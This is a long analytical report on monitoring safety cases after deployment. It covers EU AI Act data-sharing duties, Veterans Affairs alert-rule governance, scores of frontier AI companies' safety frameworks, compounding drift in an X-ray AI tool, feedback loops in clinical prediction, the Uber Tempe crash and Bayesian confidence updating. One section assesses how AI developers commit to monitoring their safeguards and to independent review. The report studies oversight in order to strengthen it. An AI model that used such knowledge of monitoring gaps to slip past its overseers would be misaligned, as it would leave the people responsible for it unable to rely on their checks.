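Dividing the duties works only if each side has the data it needs, and often the other side holds it.

| Question | Who has the answer | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients turned out to have cancer? | Deployer | The developer can't calculate a miss rate without it |
| Do clinicians form their own view before opening the result? | Deployer | The developer's safety argument may assume that they do |
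| Has anybody built a local fix for a fault? | Deployer | The developer's next update could break the fix |
| What changed in the latest version? | Developer | The deployer has to decide which tests to repeat |
| Have other hospitals reported the same problem? | Developer | The deployer would know to look for it |

The AI Act only partly closes these gaps. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 tells deployers to inform the developer "where relevant". Neither phrase clearly obliges a hospital to share its monthly miss rate. A hospital would have to report a serious incident, but a slow rise in missed cancers might never produce an incident that anyone recognised. The deployer's duty to monitor also depends on the developer's instructions, so vague instructions weaken that duty.

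The six-month minimum for logs is too short for the X-ray tool. A missed cancer may not be discovered for a year, and by then the hospital could have deleted the record of what the tool reported. The Act also says the period should suit the system's purpose, which here probably means several years.

### Decision support at US Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for veterans. Its software applies rules to patients' records and gives staff alerts, reminders and suggested orders. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses Leveson's hazard analysis method to study how the VA looks after these rules, and reports problems with most of the governance conditions.

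The most obvious problem was a lack of resources. The VA has about 4,000 rules and three or four people to manage them. Four people each working 1,600 hours a year could spend only about 1.6 hours a year on each rule, even if they did nothing else, and they also have to write new rules and repair broken ones.

Once a rule is in use, nobody is responsible for checking whether it still matches medical guidelines or helps patients. A committee of clinicians requests the rule and an IT team builds it, and many groups wrongly assume that the IT team also does this checking. The VA records its reasons for approving each rule, which Thomas and colleagues say many organisations struggle to do, but nothing links those reasons to the rule in operation. When a guideline changes, the committee may not be able to tell which rules it affects.

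Reports don't reliably reach the people who could act on them. The IT team learns that a rule is broken mainly when a clinician chooses to report it. The detailed logs are available for only 30 days, which makes older faults hard to diagnose. The team also gets no structured feedback from investigations into patient harm, even when a rule directly caused the harm.

The VA has other data that nobody is responsible for using. Its software records clinicians as overriding about 90% of alerts, but that figure includes clicking "OK" on messages that have no other button. The VA would have to separate these messages from alerts that call for action before it could use the override rate as an indicator of alarm fatigue.

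Information also fails to pass between the VA and its software supplier, Oracle. About a third of the rules come from Oracle, which doesn't reliably tell the VA about new versions, so some are several versions out of date. The VA often writes extra rules to fill gaps in Oracle's, and Oracle's next update can conflict with them.

Ownership has to extend across departments because a rule that helps one department can cause problems in another. For example, one rule automatically updates the weight that doctors use to calculate drug doses. This helps on inpatient wards, where doctors often forget to enter a weight. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy, and an update after a visit to another clinic can make the treatment plan inaccurate until somebody reviews it. Each department's preference is reasonable. A companion report, *A Safety Management System for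 Health Information Technology* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), warns that a safety change in one part of a system may affect other parts, so safety work must not become fragmented.

Thomas and colleagues recommend giving the rules a formal owner whose role would survive reorganisations and staff turnover. They also want the IT team to have enough staff to look for problems instead of waiting for reports.

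The study relies heavily on interviews and doesn't measure how many patients these gaps harmed. Leveson, who developed the method, also co-wrote the study. But the main findings don't depend on the method, because any hospital could find out how many rules it has, how many people look after them and how long it keeps its logs.

### How AI companies plan to monitor their own safeguards

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it meets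 the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These are some of the results that bear on monitoring.

| What the framework should commit the company to | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75% (six companies) | Ten companies scored at least 50% |
| Monitoring what its models are capable of | 64% (Anthropic) | The lowest was 0% |
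| Monitoring whether its safeguards still work | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Six companies scored 10% or less |
| Having outsiders repeat its tests of safeguards | 50% (Anthropic) | Ten companies scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven companies scored 0% |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | All 12 companies scored 0% |

The frameworks are much more specific about deciding whether to release a model than about checking its safeguards afterwards. Safety cases that owners write mainly to win approval have the same weakness.

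Even the better commitments can lack parts of a usable condition. For models that needed stricter safeguards, Anthropic's framework required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable, which is close to setting a trigger. But it required reviews of the system only at a "reasonable cadence", so an outsider couldn't tell whether a review was late.

Commitments can also become vaguer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed what its monitoring would draw on, including incidents of misuse and continued testing of safeguards. The next version replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring", which removed the specific items needed to count overdue or missing checks.

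The scores need some caution because they measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Companies also get credit for having a process without any test of whether it works, and some scores depend on the researchers' judgement. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally and published its reasons.

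A low score is therefore evidence that outsiders can't hold a company to checking its safeguards, because its framework doesn't specify what the company will check or when. It is only weak evidence that the company neglects those safeguards.

### Do governance indicators become paperwork?

Many governance indicators count records, and staff can improve a record without improving safety. A manager under pressure to reduce the backlog of actions can close one early or extend its deadline. Staff may also stop raising problems, because each one adds to the backlog. At worst, clinicians spend time producing figures that improve while the hospital's wards become less safe.

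The best protection is to check whether a few records are accurate. Suppose a reviewer picks 20 closed actions at random and checks in person whether staff fixed each problem. The chance of finding no unfixed problems would be only 0.3% if a quarter of all closed actions were unfixed, but 36% if 5% were. A small sample is enough to expose widespread false closure, though it will often miss occasional cases. The hospital should also investigate a sudden fall in new findings before treating it as good news.

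It helps to keep the list short, so the hospital can stop collecting any result that would never change what anybody does. Drills are also harder to fake than documents, because they show whether staff can switch off the tool. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA their highest score for emergency procedures partly because its framework commits it to regular safety drills.

### The case for independent review

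When an organisation monitors its own governance, even honest managers judge it badly. Leveson describes "defensive avoidance", in which people dismiss or play down a warning because it is stressful or conflicts with another pressing goal. For example, a medical director who championed the X-ray tool may sincerely conclude that three overdue actions are minor.

Separating roles inside the organisation helps somewhat. OpenAI's framework gives a board committee access to information about safety decisions and lets the board reverse those decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored this arrangement at 90%. The framework also has a separate group of safety advisers, but the company's leaders can decide without them, so the group doesn't meet the condition that somebody has authority to stop.

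External reviewers have drawbacks too. They cost money, know less about the system than its staff, and may go easy on a client who could hire somebody else next year. Their terms of reference can also exclude important questions. Anthropic's framework committed the company to an outside review roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the company followed its procedures without assessing whether its safeguards worked.

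The Bhopal audit checked whether the safeguards worked and found that many didn't, but it failed because nobody made the company respond. A useful review therefore needs access to the equipment and data as well as the procedures, and somebody has to return by a fixed date to check the corrections. The reviewer should choose which records to examine and send the full report to the board or regulator as well as to the managers concerned. A hospital could arrange much of this cheaply by exchanging reviewers with another hospital for a few days a year.

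Regulators can monitor more independently, but their powers don't cover every system. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order access to its AI systems and appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The first group excludes AI related to regulated products such as medical devices, so the AI Office is unlikely to audit a hospital's X-ray tool.

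## How failures in one layer affect the others

A hospital can monitor all four layers and still miss a serious decline. Several small changes can combine into a large one, and a change in one layer can hide a problem in another or make it worse.

### Three changes that stay below their triggers

Suppose the hospital with the X-ray tool had set each trigger separately, at double the original value. Nobody has to respond until the tool misses 10% of cancers, clinicians fail to catch 40% of those misses, or the number of patients with cancer doubles. The hospital then opens the service to more people. A year later, the figures look like this.

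| | At approval | A year later | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays that show cancer | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Share of these that the tool misses | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Share of the tool's misses that clinicians fail to catch | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who go home undiagnosed | 10 | About 34 | None |

No figure has reached its trigger, but about 3.4 times as many patients go home undiagnosed (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). If all three figures had risen to just under their triggers, nearly eight times as many patients would go home undiagnosed.

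Part of the increase may not be a problem. Many of the extra patients might have had no X-ray under the old rules, and the hospital now finds about 1,466 cancers instead of 990. The share of cancers that go undiagnosed is a better test of the safety case, and it has risen from 1% to 2.25%. The claim that the tool and clinicians together miss no more than 2% is therefore no longer true.

Stricter triggers would help only if the hospital could detect smaller changes. To keep the total below double, it would have to set all three triggers about 26% above the original values. For the tool, that means detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 6.3%, which takes about 1,900 confirmed cancers by the formula used earlier. A hospital that sees 200 a year would need more than nine years.

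The multiplication also assumes independence, with the cancers that the tool misses no harder for clinicians than other cancers, and the new patients' cancers no harder to spot than earlier patients'. Suppose instead that half the cancers are obvious and half are faint. The tool misses 1% of the obvious ones and 14% of the faint ones, while clinicians working alone would miss 10% and 50%. The averages are still 7.5% and 30%, but about 53 of the 1,500 patients go home undiagnosed instead of 34, because the tool and the clinicians tend to miss the same cancers. If clinicians were especially good at spotting the cancers that the tool tends to miss, the total would be lower than 34. The hospital can avoid this error by measuring clinicians on cancers that the tool missed.

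The three changes may also share a cause. Opening the service to more people brings in different patients, whose X-rays the tool may read less accurately, and gives each clinician more X-rays to read, so the three figures could all rise together. Leveson gives an example from the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a single cause could disable the blowout preventer's backup units together.

### Operators who make up for a weaker tool

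If the tool's miss rate doubles to 10%, it misses 100 cancers in every 1,000. Clinicians who notice the decline may read more carefully and catch 90% of those misses instead of the usual 80%. Ten patients then go home undiagnosed, as before, so a chart of patient outcomes shows no change.

The hospital has nevertheless lost much of its protection. If a few clinicians leave and the catch rate falls back to 80%, the number of undiagnosed patients doubles to 20. An investigator would probably blame the clinicians, because their performance changed last, although they are only back to the rate assumed in the safety case. The hospital could have seen the problem earlier by counting the errors that clinicians corrected, which had risen from 40 to 90.

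Something similar may have happened in Uber's tests. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's vehicles had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software's designers had not allowed for. The NTSB doesn't say how often operators took over for these pedestrians. Without that number, nobody can tell how much the software and the operators each contributed to the safety of the earlier trips. Uber could have counted these takeovers, because it asked operators to mark on a tablet whether each takeover was critical.

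### Treatment that changes the score

A prediction can also look wrong because somebody acted on it. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider software that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Clinicians can respond by booking an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return.

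In an invented example, the software flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without appointments, 80 of the flagged patients (40%) and 40 of the others (5%) would return. If clinicians book an appointment for every flagged patient, and this prevents half of their returns, only 40 of the 200 return. The software's warnings then appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. More effective appointments would make the software appear even less accurate.

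The opposite error is also possible. Feng and colleagues point out that a hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whom the software had rated as high-risk. The warning would then look correct partly because it helped cause the readmission.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when hospitals train models on records that earlier predictions have altered. They used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They compared models at a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that each caught 90% of the patients it was meant to catch, and measured specificity, the share of other patients for whom a model correctly gave no warning.

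- A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.
- A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% if the hospital was already using another model to predict kidney injury.
- When the hospital introduced both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

A plausible reason is that patients whom doctors saved are recorded as survivors, so a model trained on those records underestimates how dangerous the warning signs are without treatment.

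The size of the effect depends on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works. Vaid and colleagues tried a range of values for both, because hospitals rarely know them in advance. They found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when a model has been used in a patient's care.

Such a record would also help a hospital interpret a falling score. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 1.83 million records in which four models got gradually worse over two and a half years because the patients changed. Successful treatment could produce the same downward trend but would call for a different response. A hospital that mistook successful treatment for a change in patients might retrain or switch off a model that was saving lives.

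### Ways to score predictions that people act on

The simplest remedy is to score the software only on patients who got no appointment, since nobody has altered their outcomes, but this can make a change in operator practice look like a collapse in technical performance. In the example, the software correctly flags 80 of the 120 patients who would return, or 67%. Suppose clinicians at first book appointments for half of the flagged patients and none of the others. Among patients without appointments, 80 return, and the software flagged 40 of them (50%). As clinicians come to trust the software, they book appointments for 90% of flagged patients. Now 48 patients without appointments return, and the software flagged only 8 of them (17%).

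The hospital could correct for this with weights. If one in ten flagged patients gets no appointment, it can count each untreated patient as ten. The 8 returns become 80, and the score goes back to 67%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, doubt that hospitals can rely on this. The hospital would need to know each patient's exact chance of getting treatment, which changes as clinicians' trust changes. Large weights also let a handful of patients determine the result.

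Feng and colleagues instead propose checking whether the predicted risks are right among untreated patients. In the example, 40% of flagged patients without an appointment return, whether clinicians book appointments for half of the flagged patients or for 90%. This check can detect a change in the software's performance if either of two conditions holds:

- Clinicians decide whom to treat using only the predicted risk and other recorded facts.
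- Clinicians also use something unrecorded, such as how frail a patient looks, but the resulting bias stays the same over time. It then cancels out when the hospital compares one period with another.

The method combines this check with a form of CUSUM chart and keeps the data for monitoring separate from the data for retraining. In a test on software that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, the chart raised an alarm for a fixed version during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a repeatedly retrained version stayed accurate. The method still needs some high-risk patients to go untreated. As clinicians come to trust the software more, fewer of these patients go untreated, and the hospital may take longer to notice a decline in accuracy.

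A hospital could also decide at random which flagged patients get an appointment. The two groups would then be comparable, apart from chance differences. But if the hospital withheld appointments from one in 20 flagged patients, 10 patients would go without and about two more would return to hospital than otherwise. That might be acceptable if the hospital had too few appointments for everyone and patients had agreed to take part. For a sepsis alert, the same design would be indefensible because it would mean withholding antibiotics from people who may die without them.

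It is easier to justify randomising only borderline patients, for whom clinicians are unsure whether treatment would help, but this provides no evidence about the patients at highest risk. Another option is to hide the prediction at random and let clinicians treat everyone as they think best. Some patients would then miss a useful warning, so this is fairest before anybody knows whether the warnings help.

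The choice of measure also matters. In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues compare monitoring the average accuracy of predictions, the accuracy within chosen groups, and whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. The last is the most sensitive to change but the hardest to interpret, because an alarm may concern a very small group or may mean that the software was inaccurate from the start.

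### Practical drift

Practical drift, unlike environment drift, comes from the people who run the system. It often starts with a sensible decision. As Denney and Pai describe it, staff relax a safeguard to improve the service, and no accident follows. They then relax another, and the continuing lack of accidents hides the growing risk. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is exceeding the speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but is generally riskier.

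Suppose the hospital's safety case allows each clinician to read 12 X-rays an hour. A queue builds up, so managers raise the limit to 14. Nobody reports a missed cancer in the next three months, so they raise it to 16 and later to 18.

Those quiet months are weak evidence. With 200 cancers a year and the original error rates, about two patients a year go home undiagnosed, so 61% of quarters would have no such cases by chance alone. If the faster pace doubled the number to four a year, 37% of quarters would still have none. The evidence is even weaker because a missed cancer may not come to light for a year, and by then managers could have raised the limit three more times.

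Some limits are too cautious, and Denney and Pai want to identify safeguards that staff can relax without making the system less safe. The hospital could test a faster pace with planted errors before adopting it. It should also keep measuring against the original limit, because if it counted only the hours in which clinicians exceeded the current limit, raising the limit would make its record look better. In an example of aircraft that steer themselves while taxiing, Denney and Pai relax a safeguard to get more use out of the runway but still count every breach of the original requirement.

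### Alarms that compete for attention

Every alarm takes somebody's time, and that person may also be a safeguard elsewhere in the safety case. The detector described earlier, which looks for X-rays outside the tool's operational design domain, raises 585 alarms per 10,000 X-rays. Suppose the hospital makes it more sensitive, so that it catches 95 of the 100 unusual X-rays instead of 90, but its false-alarm rate doubles to 10%. It then raises 500 more alarms, which take about 42 hours of clinicians' time at five minutes each.

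The benefit is small because only about 2% of X-rays show cancer, so the five extra unusual X-rays contain 0.1 cancers on average. The tool misses about 10 cancers per 10,000 X-rays, and the hospital relies on clinicians to catch most of them. If the extra alarms lowered the clinicians' catch rate by more than one percentage point, the hospital would miss more cancers than before. The person in charge of the detector wouldn't notice, because the detector's results would have improved.

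There is little evidence from hospitals about how large this effect is. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 20 studies, found only two that evaluated a tool after deployment. In one of the other studies, doctors from two Japanese emergency departments tried out a tool that predicts tears in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. They raised concerns about alert fatigue before the tool was deployed.

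A hospital can at least count the alarms that each person receives from all sources during a shift. Anyone who wants to add an alarm should have to show what problems it will detect and whose time it will take. Removing an alarm also has risks, because another safeguard may depend on it.

### The Uber crash, layer by layer

The road in Tempe was dry and lit, and the car was on an approved route at an approved speed. The pedestrian was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, but its engineers had not designed the software to expect anyone to cross away from a crosswalk.

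The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it couldn't determine that the pedestrian was moving across the road. When it predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm and gave the operator no warning during that time. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

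The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. They also cited research showing that people are poor at watching for rare automation failures and tend to get worse as the automation becomes more reliable.

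About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. This let it run more cars, and a new tablet had made it easier to log unusual events. But the remaining operator now had to do both jobs and no longer had a colleague who might notice them using a phone. The operator hadn't touched the tablet for 19 minutes before the crash, so the tablet wasn't what distracted them.

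Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. They found 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber kept records only of the checks that found something, so it couldn't calculate how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Random checks would have been effective and taken little effort. A supervisor who looked at five random moments from a trip like this one would have had about an 87% chance of seeing the operator looking down at least once.

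The decisions were more dangerous together than separately, because each one relied on a safeguard that was already weak.

| Decision | What it relied on | Condition of that safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Uber made the software delay emergency braking | An operator who was watching the road | Supervisors rarely checked |
| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving | Uber's own software and the operator | The software didn't brake hard if a crash was unavoidable |
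| Uber removed the second operator | One operator staying attentive alone | Uber had no effective measures against complacency |
| Arizona let Uber test without applying or submitting a safety plan | Uber managing the risks itself | Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan |

Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the benefit. Uber had switched the system off mainly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, a problem it solved after the crash. Uber also removed the braking delay, went back to two operators and installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

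### Separate dashboards or a joint model

If Uber had monitored each layer on a separate dashboard, most of the dashboards would probably have looked normal. The software reported no sensor or system failures on the trip. The operator had completed the training, had no reprimands and had recently won a performance award. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, but in 33 of those, another vehicle had hit the Uber vehicle.

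A joint model shows how the safeguards depend on one another. It doesn't require any probabilities, and can be as simple as Leveson's diagram of the control structure with a note beside each safeguard listing what it relies on. With such a model, Uber managers who wanted to remove the second operator could have looked up everything that relied on operators and found the braking delay. They would then have had to ask how Uber knew that its operators were watching the road.

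Denney and Pai's model quantifies the risk of an accident, which it represents as a chain of events that safeguards can interrupt. Engineers update each safeguard's estimated reliability from operating data, and the model recalculates the risk. The model can therefore show that a weakened safeguard has raised the risk before anybody gets hurt.

Joint models take a lot of work to build and maintain. With 40 conditions, there are 780 pairs that might affect each other, and somebody has to revise the model whenever the software, staffing or procedures change. Few organisations have people to spare for this, and an outdated model can mislead staff who trust it.

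Teams can usually measure how often a component fails, but they have much less data on how often two safeguards fail together. Planted errors provide a usable estimate of human error in routine work such as reading X-rays, so Leveson goes too far in doubting that anyone can quantify human error in supervising complex automation. Her doubt is much more convincing for rare emergencies, which operators may face once in a career.

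A precise result can also hide these weaknesses. Leveson cites a report on five airliner accidents and one near-accident that engineers had calculated to be one-in-a-billion events or rarer. In several cases, the calculation had led them to leave out specific protection. Denney and Pai acknowledge similar concerns about rare events. Their worked example covers a single scenario, and their prototype carries forward only the best estimate for each safeguard, without its uncertainty. They suggest comparing the current risk with the approved risk instead of relying on the absolute figure. This helps when the same error affects both figures, but not when the model omits an important dependency.

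A small model can estimate how often the X-ray tool and the clinicians both miss a cancer. Suppose that, in a year under the wider rules, the hospital sees 300 cancers and the tool misses 7.5% of them. Clinicians also fail to catch 30 of 100 planted errors. The tool's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%, so the hospital can't rule out that the tool is no worse than before. If the planted errors resemble the tool's real ones, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 2.25% of cancers go undiagnosed, with a range of roughly 1.4% to 3.7%. The hospital can be fairly confident that this share has risen from the original 1%, but it can't yet tell whether it is above the 2% limit. A dashboard that displayed only "2.25%" would hide that uncertainty.

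Most deployers can reasonably keep a separate indicator and owner for each condition and model jointly only the few safeguards that back each other up. The owners should tell one another about changes before making them. At this hospital, the manager who wants to widen eligibility would have to ask the head of radiology whether clinicians have time to read the extra X-rays, and ask the clinical safety lead whether anyone has tested the tool on the new patients.

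## Revising confidence in the case from operating data

A safety case already rests on test results when the first operating data arrive. A few weeks of new data should inform the case without replacing those results. Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine the two. Denney and Pai use it to recalculate the chance of an accident, while Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from it to recalculate confidence in a single claim.

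### Updating a safeguard on a taxiing aircraft

In Denney and Pai's taxiing example, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. If something obscures the centreline markings, the aircraft could run off the side. One safeguard disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. In 32 flight tests, this safeguard worked 24 times and failed 8 times.

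Denney and Pai describe their knowledge of the safeguard with a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Its two parameters are the numbers of successes and failures, so the tests give Beta(24, 8). Statisticians call this the prior, because it comes before the new data. If the safeguard then succeeds *y* times and fails *x* times in operation, the update is simple addition:

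Beta(*s*, *f*) becomes Beta(*s* + *y*, *f* + *x*), with mean (*s* + *y*) / (*s* + *f* + *y* + *x*)

The prior is based on 32 tests and has a mean of 24/32, or 75%. Staff then loosen the safeguard, letting the aircraft stray further before the neural network disengages. In the next ten operations, the safeguard breaks its original requirement four times. Updating the prior with these results gives Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 71.4%. The estimate falls only slightly because the 32 tests outweigh the ten operations.

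Denney and Pai also update the chance that something obscures the markings, from 5% to 6.7%. They put both new figures into the case's risk model, and the chance of an overrun rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 operations. Dividing the current risk by the approved risk gives a risk ratio of 1.49.

The overrun stays in the official "low" risk category because aviation authorities commonly sort risks into a grid with five levels of probability and five of severity, and each cell covers a wide range. The increase is visible in the ratio but not in the category. When staff also delay the emergency braking, the chance of an overrun reaches about 2.4 in 10,000. This is 15 times the approved level and breaks the safety target, although no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio over time, since a rising line could reveal practical drift before an accident happens.

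The ratio doesn't identify what changed. The estimated chance of obscured markings rose by a third, while the safeguard's estimated failure rate rose by only a seventh. Engineers who saw only the 1.49 might tighten the safeguard instead of repainting the runway. They should look at the two updates separately, because the first reflects the system's surroundings and the second how staff run it.

A ratio of 1 can also be falsely reassuring if the approved risk was too high. Denney and Pai's indicator for this setting allows one overrun per 100,000 operations, but their baseline estimate is already 1.6 per 100,000. These figures are illustrative, but a real airline would need to check the current risk against the target as well as the baseline.

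### Which operations count as a success

The weak point in the example is that Denney and Pai count the six operations without a recorded failure as successes for the safeguard. But when they update the chance of obscured markings, they assume the markings were obscured in only four of the ten operations. If so, the safeguard wasn't needed in the six operations counted as successes, and it failed in all four where it was needed.

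| Operations counted | Successes | Failures | Updated distribution | Mean | Chance of at least this many failures if the safeguard were still 75% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | 4 | Beta(30, 12) | 71.4% | 22% |
| Only those that needed the safeguard | 0 | 4 | Beta(24, 12) | 66.7% | 0.4% |

With the second count, the risk ratio would be about 1.7 instead of 1.49, assuming the risk from obscured markings rises in proportion to the safeguard's failure rate.

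The last column matters more than the change in the mean. Four failures in ten could easily be bad luck, but four in four is strong evidence that the loosened safeguard is worse than the one tested. Even 66.7% is too generous, because the formula assumes the safeguard's reliability never changed and so gives the old tests full weight. After a deliberate change, engineers should give the old results less weight or start again.

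The error also grows over time. Suppose an airline completes 1,000 operations, needs the safeguard in 50 of them, and sees it fail 20 times. The safeguard's estimated reliability is 97% when counting every operation, but 66% when counting only the 50 that needed it.

The airline therefore has to record each time the aircraft needs the safeguard, preferably with an independent instrument, because a safeguard that misses a problem won't log it. The X-ray hospital's catch rate is already based only on cases where the safeguard was needed, namely the tool's errors.

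### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Heinemann use Subjective Logic, a method of calculation that splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd and Heinemann use the example of software that detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.08%. They then add some uncertainty by hand because they don't know how good the test data are. This is sensible, since a large number of unrepresentative images would also produce a very low uncertainty.

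They ran the software in a driving simulator, where they knew the position of every cone. A video frame violates the indicator if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. The monitor groups the frames into windows of ten and calculates an opinion for each one. Three violations in a window, for example, give a belief of 58%, a disbelief of 25% and an uncertainty of 17%.

Up to this point, the arithmetic agrees with Bayesian updating that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The two methods differ in how the window changes the original claim. Bayesian updating would add the window's counts to the test counts, which would lower belief only from 95.6% to 95.5%. Herd and Heinemann consider this too slow, because a violation may call for prompt action, whereas an absence of violations is only weak evidence that all is well. Their rule also adds the counts, but then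 moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief calculated from the window.

If the share of belief that moves across equals the window's disbelief, a quarter of it moves after the window with three violations, and belief falls to about 72%. Later windows without violations only add their counts, so it would take more than 1,000 such windows for belief to return to 95%. Belief would recover faster if the engineers had added a lot of uncertainty at the start. In the simulation, the software missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, and belief fell and then slowly recovered.

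Under this rule, belief no longer estimates how often the software works. Suppose the safety case allows 5% of frames to violate the indicator, and the actual rate stays at 5%. If every second window contains one violation, the same calculation shows belief falling from 96% to about 42% within 200 frames, and it keeps falling. An engineer couldn't compare that figure with a required success rate or use it in a risk model like Denney and Pai's.

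Keeping the alarm and the estimate separate would be better. A short window can trigger an alarm after a few violations while a Bayesian estimate changes slowly. Herd and Heinemann suggest a similar approach for future work, attaching fast and slow indicators to separate claims. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that staff don't keep switching a function on and off.

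The cone monitor also has the same counting problem as the taxiing example. It records a frame with no nearby cones as a success, so confidence in a car's cone detection could grow after hours of driving on a road without roadworks. The method then adds these frames to test results that count individual cones, as if a frame and a cone were the same kind of trial. Skipping empty frames and counting cones throughout would easily fix both problems.

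Herd and Heinemann's experiment shows that their rule behaves as designed. They didn't compare it with a Bayesian rule or check whether it leads to better decisions. On a real road, there is also no record of which cones the car failed to detect.

### Accidents too rare to count

A prior matters most when there are few data. In the driving-image study by Herd and colleagues, switching from a pessimistic to an optimistic prior left the estimate for clear days at 65% but raised the estimate for foggy dawns and dusks, which had 22 observations, from 22% to 28%. For catastrophes, there may be no observations, in which case the estimate depends heavily on what people believed beforehand.

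Assessors often can't justify a complete prior, which assigns a plausibility to every possible failure rate. They may be able to justify a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal". Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the least favourable result (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*).

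Let *a* be the confidence that the system meets its design goal *g*, and let *b* be the highest failure rate that the safety case can accept. After *n* operations without a failure, confidence that the rate is no higher than *b* is at least:

*a*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The formula describes the most sceptical assessor whose beliefs still fit the statement. This assessor thinks a good system would only just meet the goal and a bad one would be only just worse than the limit, so a bad system could easily produce a long clean record by luck.

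Suppose an airline's goal is one overrun in a million operations, its limit is one in 100,000, and it wants to be 95% confident that it is within the limit.

| Confidence beforehand that the aircraft meets the goal | Operations needed without an overrun |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

A standard test without a prior would need about 300,000 operations. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the standard result describes how severely the test would challenge an unreliable system, while the Bayesian result is a probability that the failure rate is low enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that strong prior confidence could make the road testing needed for self-driving cars feasible.

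The saving is only as reliable as the 90% figure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal methods to elicit such figures from experts, who consider the test results, the quality of the development work and experience with similar systems. These methods let others inspect a judgement but can't guarantee that it is right. If one expert would defend 80% and another 90%, the airline should report both rows of the table.

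Under conservative inference, one failure can also badly damage a strong claim. Salako and Muhammad imagine a monitor in a self-driving car that decides many times a second whether to intervene. It makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second, could make that many in about a day.

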